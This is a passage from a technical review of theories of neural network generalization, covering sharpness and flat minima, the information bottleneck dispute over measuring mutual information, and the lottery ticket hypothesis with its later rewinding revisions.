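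| Networks | Number | Correlation between sharpness and test error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vision transformers trained on ImageNet | 56 | Near zero or negative |
| CLIP image models fine-tuned on ImageNet | 72 | No useful relation on ImageNet, negative on unusual images such as sketches |
| BERT language models fine-tuned to compare sentences | 50 | At most 0.04 |
| ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 | 200 | Strong among networks with the same data augmentation, but 0.30 or −0.36 overall, depending on the definition |
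| Vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | 200 | No strong positive relation, and −0.68 under one definition |

Higher learning rates did give flatter minima. A high rate often helps when a network starts from random weights. In fine-tuning, though, it damages what the network has already learned from a much larger dataset, and the network does worse on unfamiliar images. Because the learning rate affects both flatness and generalization, flatter minima can go with better generalization in one setting and worse in another. Jiang and colleagues had worried about this kind of shared cause, and it explains how their result and this one can both be right.

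Andriushchenko and colleagues also used a simple linear model to show that no single definition of sharpness can suit all data. One version of adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the absolute values of the model's coefficients, which is a good guide to generalization when only a few inputs matter. Another equals the largest absolute value among the coefficients, which is a better guide when many inputs matter. In their experiments, the two versions could rank the same models in opposite orders.

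### Training without gradient noise

None of these studies tested whether training needs noise at all. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) did, in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, by computing every gradient from all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. With ordinary SGD, their ResNet-18 classified 95.70% of held-out images correctly. With full batches and otherwise the same settings, it classified only 75.42% correctly, which at first looks like strong support for the noise theory.

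But the full-batch network had made 300 updates and the SGD network 117,000. Training for 3,000 updates, with a retuned learning rate, raised accuracy to 87.36%. Limiting the length of each gradient, which prevents sudden jumps, raised it to 93.85%. To close the remaining gap, Geiping and colleagues used earlier mathematical work on SGD, which had found that its steps approximately minimize

loss + (η / 4) × (average squared length of the batch gradients)

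where η is the learning rate. They added the second term to the loss explicitly, doubled the learning rate, and reached 95.68%.

The program still cropped and flipped the images at random. They removed this randomness by preparing ten altered copies of the dataset in advance and never changing them. Accuracy was then 95.11%, against 95.20% for SGD on the same images. Simply adding random noise to the full-batch gradient came nowhere near closing the original gap.

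Gradient noise is therefore not necessary for good generalization, at least for standard image networks on CIFAR-10. This is also a problem for other theories that rely on gradient noise, such as the claim that it makes layers discard information. Noise may still be one way to get good generalization, since the added term imitates an effect of SGD.

The experiment does not rule out flatness as a cause. In plots of the surrounding loss, the final full-batch network looked about as flat as the SGD network, while the network from the unmodified full-batch run was visibly sharper. Training can also avoid sharp minima without any noise. Near a minimum where the loss has second derivative c, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by (1 − ηc). If ηc is more than 2, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away, so gradient descent with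 a learning rate of 0.1 cannot settle where c is above 20. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) reviews theory built on this effect, in which large steps lead to flat minima with or without noise.

### Where the claim stands

The most direct way to test flatness is to train for it. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) moves to a nearby point where the loss is higher, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. SAM often improves accuracy, although Geiping and colleagues found no significant gain in their full-batch runs.

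Even where SAM helps, flatness may not be the reason. Wen, Li and Ma (2023) studied two-layer ReLU networks in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*. In some settings, they proved that flatness implies generalization. In others, some of the flattest possible networks generalized badly, and algorithms that seek flatness also failed to find networks that generalized well. In a third group, such bad flat networks also existed, but the algorithms still found good ones, so flatness alone can't explain their success.

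*Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (October 2026) used SAM to study grokking, in which good test performance appears long after a network has fitted its training data. Networks could generalize without flatness, and seeking flatness did not reliably make them generalize, though it could make them do so much sooner. The paper also describes a two-layer network whose memorizing and generalizing solutions are equally flat. With enough training data, the generalizing solution has smaller weights, so weight size distinguishes the two.

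The flat-minima theory has failed as a general explanation of why networks generalize. Keskar's observation holds for networks like the ones he and his colleagues trained, but flatness is neither necessary nor sufficient for generalization, and in several modern settings the correlation between the two disappears or reverses. Flatness may still contribute to generalization in particular cases, as the grokking result suggests.

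Some researchers are still looking for a better measure. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes one that, according to its title, correlates strongly with generalization. The winner of the 2019 comparison also correlated strongly with it. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) instead recommends dropping the idea that flatter is always better and interpreting sharpness in light of the learned function's complexity.

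The flat-minima theory has been more useful in practice than as an explanation of generalization. *Closed-Form Steepest Descent Direction toward Flat Minima* (2026) acknowledges the rescaling objection but cites many applications in which seeking flat minima improved results. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) extends SAM to language models that learn from automatically checked answers, and reports that the change reduces their tendency to concentrate on a narrow range of responses.

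## The information bottleneck and the dispute over how to measure it

In the flat-minima theory, gradient noise steers training towards good solutions. In the information bottleneck theory, Naftali Tishby of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and his students proposed instead that the noise makes a network's layers discard details of the input that do not help to predict the label, and that the network generalizes because those details are gone. The theory drew wide attention in 2017 and was publicly disputed within months. Much of the dispute was about whether anyone can measure how much information a layer contains.

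### Mutual information and the information plane

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If a variable T takes its i-th value with probability pᵢ, its entropy is

H(T) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A variable with four equally likely values has an entropy of 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to find its value. Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells about another:

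I(X;T) = H(T) − H(T|X)

Here H(T|X) is the uncertainty about T that remains for someone who knows X. Suppose X is the suit of a playing card and T is its colour. The colour has an entropy of 1 bit. The suit determines the colour, so H(T|X) is 0 and the mutual information is 1 bit. Learning the colour also gives 1 bit of information about the suit, because it cuts the possible suits from four to two.

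In a neural network, X is the input, Y is the correct label and T is the set of activations in one layer. Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek had introduced the information bottleneck in 1999 as a general method for summarizing data. It looks for the summary T that minimizes

I(X;T) − β × I(T;Y)

The first term penalizes every bit that T keeps about the input, and the second rewards every bit that helps to predict the label. The number β sets how much weight the second term gets relative to the first. When β is 0, the best summary is empty, and when β is very large, it keeps everything relevant to the label and drops the rest, such as the wallpaper behind a cat. In 2015 Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky suggested that the layers of a deep network come close to this ideal.

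They proposed tracking this on the information plane, a graph with I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical axis. Each layer is a point on the graph. During training, the point moves up if the layer becomes more useful for predicting the label and left if the layer discards information about the input.

### The 2017 experiment

*Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) plotted these paths for a very small network. Its inputs were the 4,096 possible strings of twelve binary digits, each with one of two labels. The network passed the twelve digits through layers of 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 tanh units to two output units. A random string has an entropy of 12 bits and its label at most 1 bit, so an ideal summary could discard at least 11 of the 12 bits.

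To calculate the information, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided the range of each tanh unit, from −1 to 1, into 30 bins of equal width and replaced each activation with the number of its bin. They could then count how often each pattern of bins occurred across the 4,096 inputs.

At first the layers moved up and to the right, gaining information about both the label and the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this the fitting phase. In the much longer compression phase that followed, the layers moved left as I(X;T) fell. Early in training, gradients from different batches mostly agreed, so the weights drifted steadily in one direction. Later the average gradient became smaller than the variation between batches, and the weights moved more or less at random. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the compression to this random movement.

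Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, divided the theory into three claims:

- Training has a fitting phase and then a compression phase.
- Compression is the reason deep networks generalize well.
- Gradient noise is the reason for compression.

The claim about phases concerns whether they occur and how widely, while the other two concern causes. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's 2017 results already complicated the claim about generalization. When they trained on only 5% of the strings, compression also removed information about the label, so discarding information did not always help.

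All the information measurements in the paper came from this one artificial task. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby also trained a network on MNIST digits, but they used it only for gradient statistics.

### Infinite or constant information

An ordinary network adds no randomness, so the same input always produces the same activations. If the inputs vary continuously, an activation is a real number with unlimited decimal places, and in general it can specify the input to unlimited precision. The mutual information between the input and the activations is then infinite before, during and after training.

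The result is no more useful with a finite dataset. When the activation function is invertible, as tanh is, two different examples almost never produce exactly the same activations. The activations therefore identify the example, and I(X;T) equals the logarithm of the number of examples. For 4,096 strings, I(X;T) is 12 bits in every layer at every training step.

To get an estimate of mutual information that can vary, researchers have to make the activations less precise, either by sorting them into bins or by assuming added noise in the calculation. The estimate then depends on how much precision they remove, and where.

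A single unit with one weight can show this. Suppose the inputs are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2.5, all equally likely, and training raises the weight from 0.6 to 4. For a tanh unit, the bins have width 0.2. For a ReLU unit, five bins of width 2 cover 0 to 10, and a value on the border between two bins counts in the higher one.

| Weight | Tanh activations | Measured information | ReLU activations | Measured information |
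| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.29, 0.54, 0.72, 0.91 | 2 bits | 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.5 | 0 bits |
| 1.5 | 0.64, 0.91, 0.98, 0.999 | 0.81 bits | 0.75, 1.5, 2.25, 3.75 | 1 bit |
| 4 | 0.964, 0.9993, 0.99999, 0.999999996 | 0 bits | 2, 4, 6, 10 | 2 bits |

The tanh unit's four activations start in four different bins and all end in the top one, so the measured information about the input falls from 2 bits to 0. The ReLU unit's four activations all start in the bottom bin and end in four different bins, so its measured information rises from 0 to 2 bits. But at every weight in the table, each unit has a different activation for each of its four inputs. The exact activation therefore always identifies the input, and the true information is 2 bits throughout.

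The choice of bins can reverse the result for the same unit. If the tanh bins have borders at tanh(0), tanh(2), tanh(4) and so on, the borders get closer together toward 1, where the activations end up. The measured information in the tanh unit then rises from 0 to 2 bits, as it did for ReLU.

### Three claims under test

Saxe and colleagues first reran the 2017 experiment with the original code and saw the same two phases. They then replaced tanh with ReLU and used 100 bins between the lowest and highest activations reached during training. Information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer.

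They also tried two methods that do not use bins. One treats each activation as the centre of a small cloud of Gaussian noise, and the other uses the distances between neighbouring activations. With both methods, tanh layers could compress but ReLU layers did not. The noise-cloud method showed the same difference on MNIST, although the calculation took so much computation that they tested only one training run. Two other activation functions fitted the pattern. Softsign, which flattens at both ends but more gradually than tanh, compressed a little, and softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, did not compress.

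Their explanation is the one in the worked example. Weights usually start small and grow, which pushes tanh units onto the flat parts of the curve, where the bins cannot tell their activations apart. Saxe and colleagues calculated this exactly for a single hidden unit with Gaussian inputs. As the weight grew, the measured information rose, then fell to about 1 bit, because nearly every input ended up close to either −1 or 1. (It fell to 0 in the example above because all four inputs were positive.)

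They also respaced the bins in the original tanh network, much as in the example, and compression disappeared from most layers. When they used the computer's full precision instead of 30 bins, information in most layers stayed at 12 bits. It fell only in the last and smallest layers near the end of training, when activations had reached parts of tanh so flat that the computer rounded different activations to the same number.

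This refutes the claim that deep networks in general go through a compression phase, though the activations in the tanh networks did bunch together.

For the claim that compression causes generalization, Saxe and colleagues looked for networks in which the two come apart, and found every combination.

| Network | Measured information about the input falls | Generalizes well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tanh, original task | Yes | Yes |
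| Tanh, trained on 30% of the data | Yes | No |
| ReLU, original task | No | Yes |
| Linear, as many training examples as inputs | No | No |

Compression is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalization, at least as these methods measure it.

Rescaling a network's weights can change the measured information without changing the network's function, just as it can change simple measures of flatness. For example, a linear network might have one hidden unit with incoming weight w₁. If X is Gaussian with variance 1 and the method adds noise of variance 1 to the hidden unit for the measurement only, the measured information is ½ log₂(1 + w₁²). Increasing w₁ from 1 to 10 raises it from 0.5 to 3.3 bits, even if a smaller outgoing weight keeps the function the same. The measured information therefore cannot by itself determine how well the network generalizes.

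Invertible networks are another counterexample, and this one doesn't require an estimate of mutual information. Their layers are designed so that the input can always be worked out from the activations. If no layer loses information about the input, such a loss can't explain why the network generalizes. *How Not to Train Your Neural Network Using the Information Bottleneck*, the description of a talk, cites invertible networks with state-of-the-art performance as evidence against the theory.

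Compression could still help where it occurs. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) gives what it describes as the first rigorous generalization bound based on the information bottleneck for learned representations. The bound depends on the simplicity of both the representation and the function that computes it. This gives the idea a theoretical basis it lacked in 2017. But an upper limit on the error of networks that compress does not imply that other networks generalize badly, or that ordinary training compresses.

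The claim that gradient noise causes compression was the easiest to test. Saxe and colleagues trained tanh and ReLU networks on the full dataset at every step, which removes the noise, and compared them with networks trained by SGD. Tanh networks compressed either way and ReLU networks did not compress either way. The switch from steady drift to random wandering also occurred in ReLU networks, so it does not produce compression on its own. (As the previous section described, later work on CIFAR-10 found that good generalization does not need gradient noise either.)

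They also found a gap in the theoretical argument. According to Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, random wandering spreads the weights as widely as a low training error allows, and this maximizes uncertainty about which input produced a layer's activations. But uncertainty about the weights is different from uncertainty about the input. The wandering makes it hard to predict which weights a training run will end with. Once the run is over, the weights are fixed, and how much the activations reveal about the input depends on those particular weights.

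Some results still supported a weaker version of the intuition that a network should ignore irrelevant details. Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network on a task in which 30 inputs mattered and 70 were noise. Information about the irrelevant inputs rose briefly and then fell, but total information about the input did not fall. The network was learning the relevant inputs at the same time, so there was no separate compression phase. Marylou Gabrié and colleagues later found that ReLU networks can also compress when a task has relevant and irrelevant parts.

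### The exchange on OpenReview

Saxe and colleagues had submitted their paper to ICLR, a large machine learning conference that reviews papers publicly on OpenReview. During the review, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby posted a reply titled "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together", in which they wrote that "the authors don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly" and presented a ReLU network that did show both phases. Saxe and colleagues responded with the two bin-free methods described above and still found no compression with ReLU. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2022) recount this exchange in *Information Bottleneck*.

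Other groups tried other estimators. Morteza Noshad and colleagues applied EDGE, an estimator based on dependence graphs, to the ReLU example from the dispute and observed both phases. Ivan Chelombiev and colleagues used bins that adapted to the activations and got mixed results.

Shwartz-Ziv also worked with Alex Alemi on infinite collections of infinitely wide networks, for which researchers can compute the information more easily. Their study is included in his dissertation, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022). Lorenzen and colleagues note that the study did not find a compression phase.

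*On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) reviewed the experiments published by then. Lorenzen and colleagues count six studies in that review that observed compression, six that did not, and nine with mixed results.

The true mutual information in a continuous network is infinite, and no finite estimate is closer to it than another, so there is no good answer to which estimator in this even split is most accurate. Each method measures how well someone could recover the input from activations blurred in that method's own way. The accusation that Saxe and colleagues could not estimate mutual information correctly therefore missed the problem, which was that neither side had a finite true value to estimate. The 2019 journal version of *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* put more weight on this point. Its abstract attributes the three claims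 to assumptions that researchers made to get a finite number.

### What the bins measured

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, worked out what the falling number in the tanh networks reflected, if not lost information. They studied networks that add random noise to their activations while running, not just in the analysis. The mutual information in such a network is finite and has a definite value, and they developed a method to estimate it accurately.

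They found that I(X;T) fell when activations for examples of the same class moved closer together. Suppose the noise typically shifts an activation by 0.1. If two pictures of cats produce activations of 0.2 and 0.8, an observer can easily tell which picture the network received. If training moves both to around 0.8, the noise hides the difference, and I(X;T) falls.

Goldfeld and colleagues then returned to ordinary networks without noise, where I(X;T) is uninformative about training but activations of the same class still cluster. Binning detects these clusters because nearby activations tend to share a bin. So the earlier experiments had measured a real geometric effect, clustering, which was mislabeled as a change in I(X;T).

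Much of the disagreement arises because whether activations look clustered depends on the scale of measurement, and bins, noise clouds and neighbour distances each set their own scale. Clustering also seems a natural result of learning to classify, since the last layer has to separate the classes. This doesn't show that clustering causes good performance on new data, and Goldfeld and colleagues reported further evidence that compression and generalization may not be causally related.

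Their accurate measurements apply only to noisy networks, though. Lorenzen and colleagues objected that noisy networks differ too much from ordinary ones for these measurements to settle the original dispute.

### Exact information in 8-bit networks

Lorenzen and colleagues wanted a network in which the information has one correct, finite value that changes during training. While the network was learning, they rounded each unit's activation to one of at most 256 values (8 bits) and passed only the rounded values to the next layer. Later layers therefore could not use any difference that the rounding removed, whereas the earlier studies had binned activations only for analysis.

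They trained the 2017 architecture on the same 4,096 strings, with 50 runs for each activation function.

| Layer | Tanh network | ReLU network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output layer | Fitting, then compression | Fitting, then compression |
| Last hidden layer | Fitting and compression, with a brief earlier dip | Fitting, no compression |
| Earlier hidden layers | Almost constant | Fitting, little or no compression |

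Each side was partly right. Compression in the last hidden tanh layer was real and not just an effect of binning. But as Saxe and colleagues had said, there was no compression in the hidden ReLU layers. There was also almost none in most of the tanh layers, although the original plots had shown it there.

Lorenzen and colleagues also tried a ReLU network on MNIST with hidden layers of 16, 8, 4 and 2 units. It showed small compression phases, so whether compression occurs does not depend on the activation function alone. But the two-unit layer limited the network's accuracy to about 90%. Networks with wider layers exceeded 95%, but the information stayed at its maximum in every layer except the last. The same happened in a convolutional network, the standard type for images.

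These results are worse for the theory than the split verdict suggests. Networks that could do the task well kept nearly all the information about their inputs, so the information plane showed almost no differences between layers. Using 4-bit values revealed more differences, but also made the network fit the data less well. Coarse bins may therefore ignore distinctions that a network needs. Lorenzen and colleagues conclude that exact measurement makes the information bottleneck "a limited tool for analysing deep learning".

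They had hoped to resolve the controversy but acknowledge that they did not, because compression depended on the architecture. They did show that measurement error does not explain all of the disagreement, since some small networks compress and others do not even when the measurement is exact.

### Two phases in language models

The two-phase picture remained in use despite these results. In *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics*, de Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025) treat it as an established pattern and connect it to grokking. They trained small transformers on two algebraic tasks, one of them division with remainders. In both, measured information about the input began to fall at about the time test performance began to improve. The timing suggests a connection, but the evidence comes from only two tasks, and both changes may result from something else.

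In *Learning Is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on OLMo2, a family of open language models whose developers released copies saved at many points in training. They tracked models with 1, 7 and 32 billion weights, using 10,000 samples of web text.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict the next one. Conklin and colleagues therefore took X to be the current token, alone or with up to three tokens before it, and Y to be the same number of tokens afterwards. Binning every activation would have needed far too much memory, so they used a newer method called soft entropy, which works as follows:

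1. Scale the vector of activations for each token to length 1, so that only its direction matters.
2. Compare this direction with 100 random reference directions, and divide the token among them, giving the closest ones the largest shares.
3. Average the shares over all tokens and compute the entropy of the result.
4. Repeat this for tokens with the same X. The drop in entropy is the information about X. The same calculation with Y gives the information about the text that follows.

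The 7-billion and 32-billion parameter models showed both phases. Information about the following text rose quickly, and then, for most of training, information about the input slowly fell. In the 7-billion model, the second phase began around the time the loss started to level off. The 1-billion model completed the first phase, but then fluctuated and moved slowly away from the theoretical optimum.

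Conklin and colleagues suggest that small models lack the capacity to compress so much data. But in Pythia, another open model family, they found that the 1.4-billion-parameter model compressed while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still gaining information late in training. They point out that the Pythia models were trained on only about 7.5% as much text as the smallest OLMo2 model, so the larger Pythia model may have needed more training, and the smaller one had less to compress. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. Testing it would require models that differ only in size and amount of training data.

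They also compared 47 finished models from six families. They divided each model's information about the following text by its information about the input, and called the ratio optimality. Optimality had a rank correlation of 0.52 with average scores on six benchmarks, although they measured it on general web text rather than the benchmark questions. It did not predict how well models followed detailed instructions (0.07). The amount of information a model had about which answers human raters preferred was a better predictor of its average score (0.76).

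These results revive part of the theory. The two-phase pattern also appears in models far larger than the 2017 network, and in the 7-billion-parameter model it held up on three text collections and with 50 reference directions instead of 100. But the old measurement problem remains. Soft entropy ignores the length of the activation vectors and blurs their directions, so a fall in the measured value means that directions for different tokens have become harder to distinguish at this resolution. The cautious description, following Goldfeld and colleagues, is that activations cluster by direction during training. This method cannot establish whether the model has lost information about its input.

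The theoretical optimum is also a simplification. Conklin and colleagues could not compute the best possible trade-off for a full language model, so they used the line on which I(X;T) equals I(T;Y). A summary of X cannot contain more information about Y than about X, so no summary can cross this line. This argument works only if X contains everything the activations depend on. In these measurements, X is at most four tokens, but the activations also depend on earlier text, which can help predict what comes next. The line is therefore not a strict limit here, and a model close to it is not necessarily optimally compressed.

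Even a strict limit on this line would reveal little about the trade-off. *Caveats for information bottleneck* (2018) examines tasks in which the input fully determines the label, as it nearly does for MNIST digits. The best summaries then lie on the line until they contain the whole label. Along the line, the original objective equals (1 − β) × I(X;T). The best choice is therefore to keep nothing if β is below 1 and the whole label if β is above 1, and no value of β singles out a compromise. The paper also shows that the layers of an accurate classifier cannot exhibit the strict trade-off between compression and prediction that Tishby's group had proposed.

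Conklin and colleagues' results also differ from the original 2017 theory when they include more context. In that theory, a network that generalizes well discards input details while keeping what it needs for the prediction. With three or four tokens of context, however, information about the following text fell along with information about the input. Conklin and colleagues suggest that the two fall together because the text before and after a given point is so similar in kind.

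Conklin and colleagues say their single-token results agree with earlier work on MNIST, and they describe the 2017 study as an experiment on MNIST. The 2017 study measured information only on the twelve-digit strings, so their results agree with a much smaller and more artificial experiment than their description suggests. *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, October 2026) correctly describes the experiment as a simple two-class task.

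The claims about causes remain unresolved because Conklin and colleagues did not change compression while holding the rest of training fixed. The 47 models also differ in their data and training methods, either of which could affect both optimality and benchmark scores. The correlation holds after adjusting for model size, but not for these other differences. The ratio may still be useful. Conklin and colleagues propose it as a way to choose between saved copies of a model or decide when to stop training that takes little compute, but they have not yet tested either use.

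Spiridonov and colleagues avoid mutual information because they think the results still depend heavily on the estimator. Instead, they measure how much of the variation in a layer's input a second, simple model can reconstruct from the layer's output. This number is finite and anyone can check it, although a more powerful second model might recover more. In seven of nine image networks, it fell from nearly 100% in the first layer to between 10% and 40% in the last layer of the type they compared. They then replaced each layer's trained weights with random ones to separate the effects of learning and architecture. The trained layers preserved more of their input than the random ones in some networks and less in others.

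## Lottery tickets: a hypothesis revised by its own authors

The last two theories credited gradient noise with much of deep learning's success. The lottery ticket hypothesis concerns the random values of a network's weights before training. It came out of research on pruning, which deletes weights from a trained network to shrink it and reduce the compute it needs. Engineers had known for decades that they could often delete 90% of the weights without losing accuracy. But when they reset the remaining weights to new random values and retrained the smaller network from scratch, it usually did worse than the full network. This was puzzling because pruning had shown that a network of that size could represent a good solution.

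Frankle and Carbin reported in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018) that the small network could learn the task after all if each remaining weight started at the same value it had before the full network was trained.

### The hypothesis and the conjecture

Suppose a network has starting weights θ₀, and that during training its loss on held-out examples is lowest after j updates, when its test accuracy is a. A mask m is a list with a 1 for every weight to keep and a 0 for every weight to delete. Multiplying the starting weights by the mask gives a subnetwork, which an experimenter can train in the same way while the deleted weights stay at zero. Suppose the subnetwork's loss is lowest after j′ updates, with accuracy a′. The hypothesis is that for some mask

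j′ ≤ j, a′ ≥ a, and m keeps only a small fraction of the weights

Frankle and Carbin call such a subnetwork a winning ticket, because it got lucky in the random draw of starting weights.

Frankle and Carbin also proposed a much bolder idea, which they labelled an "untested conjecture": that SGD works by finding and training a well-initialized subnetwork. Large networks would then be easier to train because they contain more possible subnetworks, just as buying more lottery tickets raises the chance of holding a winning one.

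The hypothesis could be true and the conjecture false, because a network might contain a winning ticket and still learn in a way unrelated to it. The conjecture, not the hypothesis, would explain why large networks learn, and alignment researchers later built arguments on it. But nearly all the experiments since 2018 have tested the hypothesis.

### How to find a ticket

Frankle and Carbin found their tickets by iterative magnitude pruning:

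1. Give the network random starting weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network to the end.
3. Delete the 20% of the remaining weights that finished closest to zero.
4. Set every surviving weight back to its saved starting value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the network is small enough, then train it once more to see whether it matches the full network.

For example, pruning keeps a weight that starts at 0.02 and ends training at 0.7, then resets it to 0.02. It removes a weight that starts at 0.5 and ends at 0.01. The training runs determine only which weights the ticket includes.

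Each round of pruning keeps 80% of the remaining weights, so n rounds keep 0.8ⁿ of the original number. That is 51.2% after three rounds, 21.0% after seven, 10.7% after ten and 3.5% after fifteen. Reaching 10.7% takes ten full training runs, plus an eleventh to test the ticket. The procedure can show that a small network would have been enough, but it takes far more computation than training the large one. One-shot pruning takes less computation because it deletes all the unwanted weights after a single training run, but the tickets it finds have to be larger.

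### The first results

The smallest network in the 2018 experiments was LeNet, a fully connected network with 266,000 weights, trained on MNIST digits. A ticket with 21.1% of the weights reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network did. Test accuracy was highest with 13.5% of the weights left, about 0.3 percentage points above the full network, and fell back to the full network's level at 3.6%. (These percentages are slightly above the powers of 0.8 because Frankle and Carbin pruned the output layer at half the usual rate.)

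Frankle and Carbin also tested three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with between 1.7 and 4.3 million weights. At their best, the tickets reached their lowest validation loss 2.5 to 3.5 times as fast as the full networks and were more than three percentage points more accurate. Tickets from all three networks were still more accurate than the full networks with little more than 2% of the weights.

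In the most important experiment, a control, Frankle and Carbin kept each ticket's mask but drew new random weights from the same distribution. In LeNet, the reinitialized network's accuracy fell below the full network's when 21.1% of the weights remained, while the original ticket's did so only at 2.9%. Both had the same connections, so the difference had to come from the particular starting values. The tickets' weights moved farther during training than other weights did, so their starting values were not simply close to their final ones.

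The mask also seemed to matter, because two of the convolutional networks kept or improved their accuracy with newly initialized weights when pruning was moderate.

### Larger networks and higher learning rates

Frankle and Carbin then tried two deeper networks on CIFAR-10, VGG-19 with 20 million weights and ResNet-20 (which they called ResNet-18) with about 270,000. At the usual learning rate of 0.1 they found no winning tickets, and the subnetworks did as well with fresh random weights as with their original ones. At 0.01 the original weights helped again. But the best ResNet-20 tickets reached only 89.5% accuracy, while the full network reached 90.5% at the higher rate. The VGG-19 subnetworks also stayed slightly below the full network's accuracy.

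Warmup, which raises the learning rate gradually from zero, fixed most of this. With it, VGG-19 had winning tickets containing as little as 1.5% of the weights. ResNet-20 needed both warmup and a lower peak learning rate of 0.03, and they found no setting that worked at 0.1. They could not explain why warmup was necessary.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) had meanwhile reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*. In their experiments, pruned networks generally trained as well from new random weights as from their previously trained weights. To find out why the results seemed to conflict, they reran the lottery ticket experiment on CIFAR-10 at two learning rates. The table gives test accuracy after one-shot pruning of 80% of the weights.

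| Network | Learning rate | Full network | Pruned, original starting weights | Pruned, fresh random weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 | 0.1 | 93.76% | 93.74% | 93.72% |
| VGG-16 | 0.01 | 92.69% | 92.75% | 92.07% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.1 | 93.48% | 91.83% | 91.69% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.01 | 91.06% | 90.92% | 89.71% |

The original starting weights helped only at the low learning rate, which produced worse networks. A pruned VGG-16 trained from fresh weights at a learning rate of 0.1 was about one percentage point more accurate than the ticket trained at 0.01. Anyone who tuned the learning rate for accuracy would therefore have missed the benefit of the original weights.

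Unlike Frankle and Carbin, Liu and colleagues worked mainly with structured pruning, which deletes whole channels of a network, and there the original weights gave no advantage at either learning rate. They also used larger networks and included ImageNet, but when they deleted individual weights from ImageNet networks, even they could not get the pruned networks to train fully from fresh weights. Frankle and Carbin replied that a VGG-19 with 80% of its weights deleted is still so oversized that almost any starting weights will do, and that the original ones start to matter when more are deleted. This held in their own runs with warmup, but in Liu's runs at a learning rate of 0.1, original and fresh weights did about equally well even with 95% of VGG-16's weights deleted.

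In *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019) ran the test at a larger scale, deleting between 50% and 98% of the weights in ResNet-50 on ImageNet and in an English-to-German translation transformer. Networks pruned gradually during training did well. With a longer training schedule, a ResNet-50 with 80% of its weights gone reached 76.52% accuracy, against 76.69% for the standard full network. But when Gale and colleagues took masks from pruned networks, restored the original starting weights and trained again, the retrained networks never matched the gradually pruned ones. They thought the likely reason was the size of the models and the difficulty of the tasks.

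Within a year of the first paper, the claim that winning tickets exist had held up, but its scope had narrowed to small networks and low learning rates. Frankle accepted this limit in *A Retrospective for "Lessons Learned from The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis"*, where he describes the original result as one about "small vision networks".

### Rewinding

Frankle and Carbin repaired the hypothesis themselves, with Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy, in *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019). They rewound the surviving weights to their values after k updates instead of to their starting values. The amended hypothesis says that if a full network trains in T updates, there is some k much smaller than T, and some sparse mask, such that the subnetwork with its weights from update k matches the full network after at most T − k further updates. Setting k to 0 gives the original hypothesis.

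Rewinding worked on ImageNet. Frankle and colleagues removed 70% of the weights of ResNet-50 with no loss of accuracy when they rewound to a point 4.4% of the way through training. They could remove the same share from Inception-v3 by rewinding to 3.5%, and half the weights of SqueezeNet, a network already designed to be small, by rewinding to 6.6%.

Why should the first few percent of training make such a difference? Later that year, the same four researchers proposed an answer in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019). They took a network at update k, made two copies and trained both to the end. The copies saw the training images in different random orders and with different random alterations, but were otherwise identical. Then they blended the two sets of final weights:

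blend = α × W₁ + (1 − α) × W₂

They measured the error at 30 values of α between 0 and 1. If the error along this line never rises more than 2 percentage points above the average of the two endpoints, they call the two solutions linearly mode connected and count the network as stable from update k onwards.

The one-unit network from the section on flat minima shows how two good solutions can fail this test. Its loss is (w₁ × w₂ − 1)², so (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) both have a loss of zero. The straight line between them crosses a high barrier, with a loss of about 600 at the midpoint, (5.05, 5.05).

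Of the full networks trained with standard settings, only LeNet was stable from the start. ResNet-20 became stable 3% of the way through training and ResNet-50 at 20%. On CIFAR-10, the result was the same when every copy trained for the full number of updates, so copies made later were not stable just because they had less time to drift apart. Frankle and colleagues then ran the test on the pruned subnetworks.

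| Network and data | Full network | Subnetwork, original starting weights | Same mask, fresh random weights | Subnetwork becomes stable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet, MNIST | 98.3% | 98.2% | 97.5% | At the start |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10, low learning rate | 88.8% | 89.0% | 84.7% | At the start |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10, low learning rate | 91.7% | 91.6% | 90.2% | At the start |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 91.7% | 88.5% | 88.8% | 0.8% into training |
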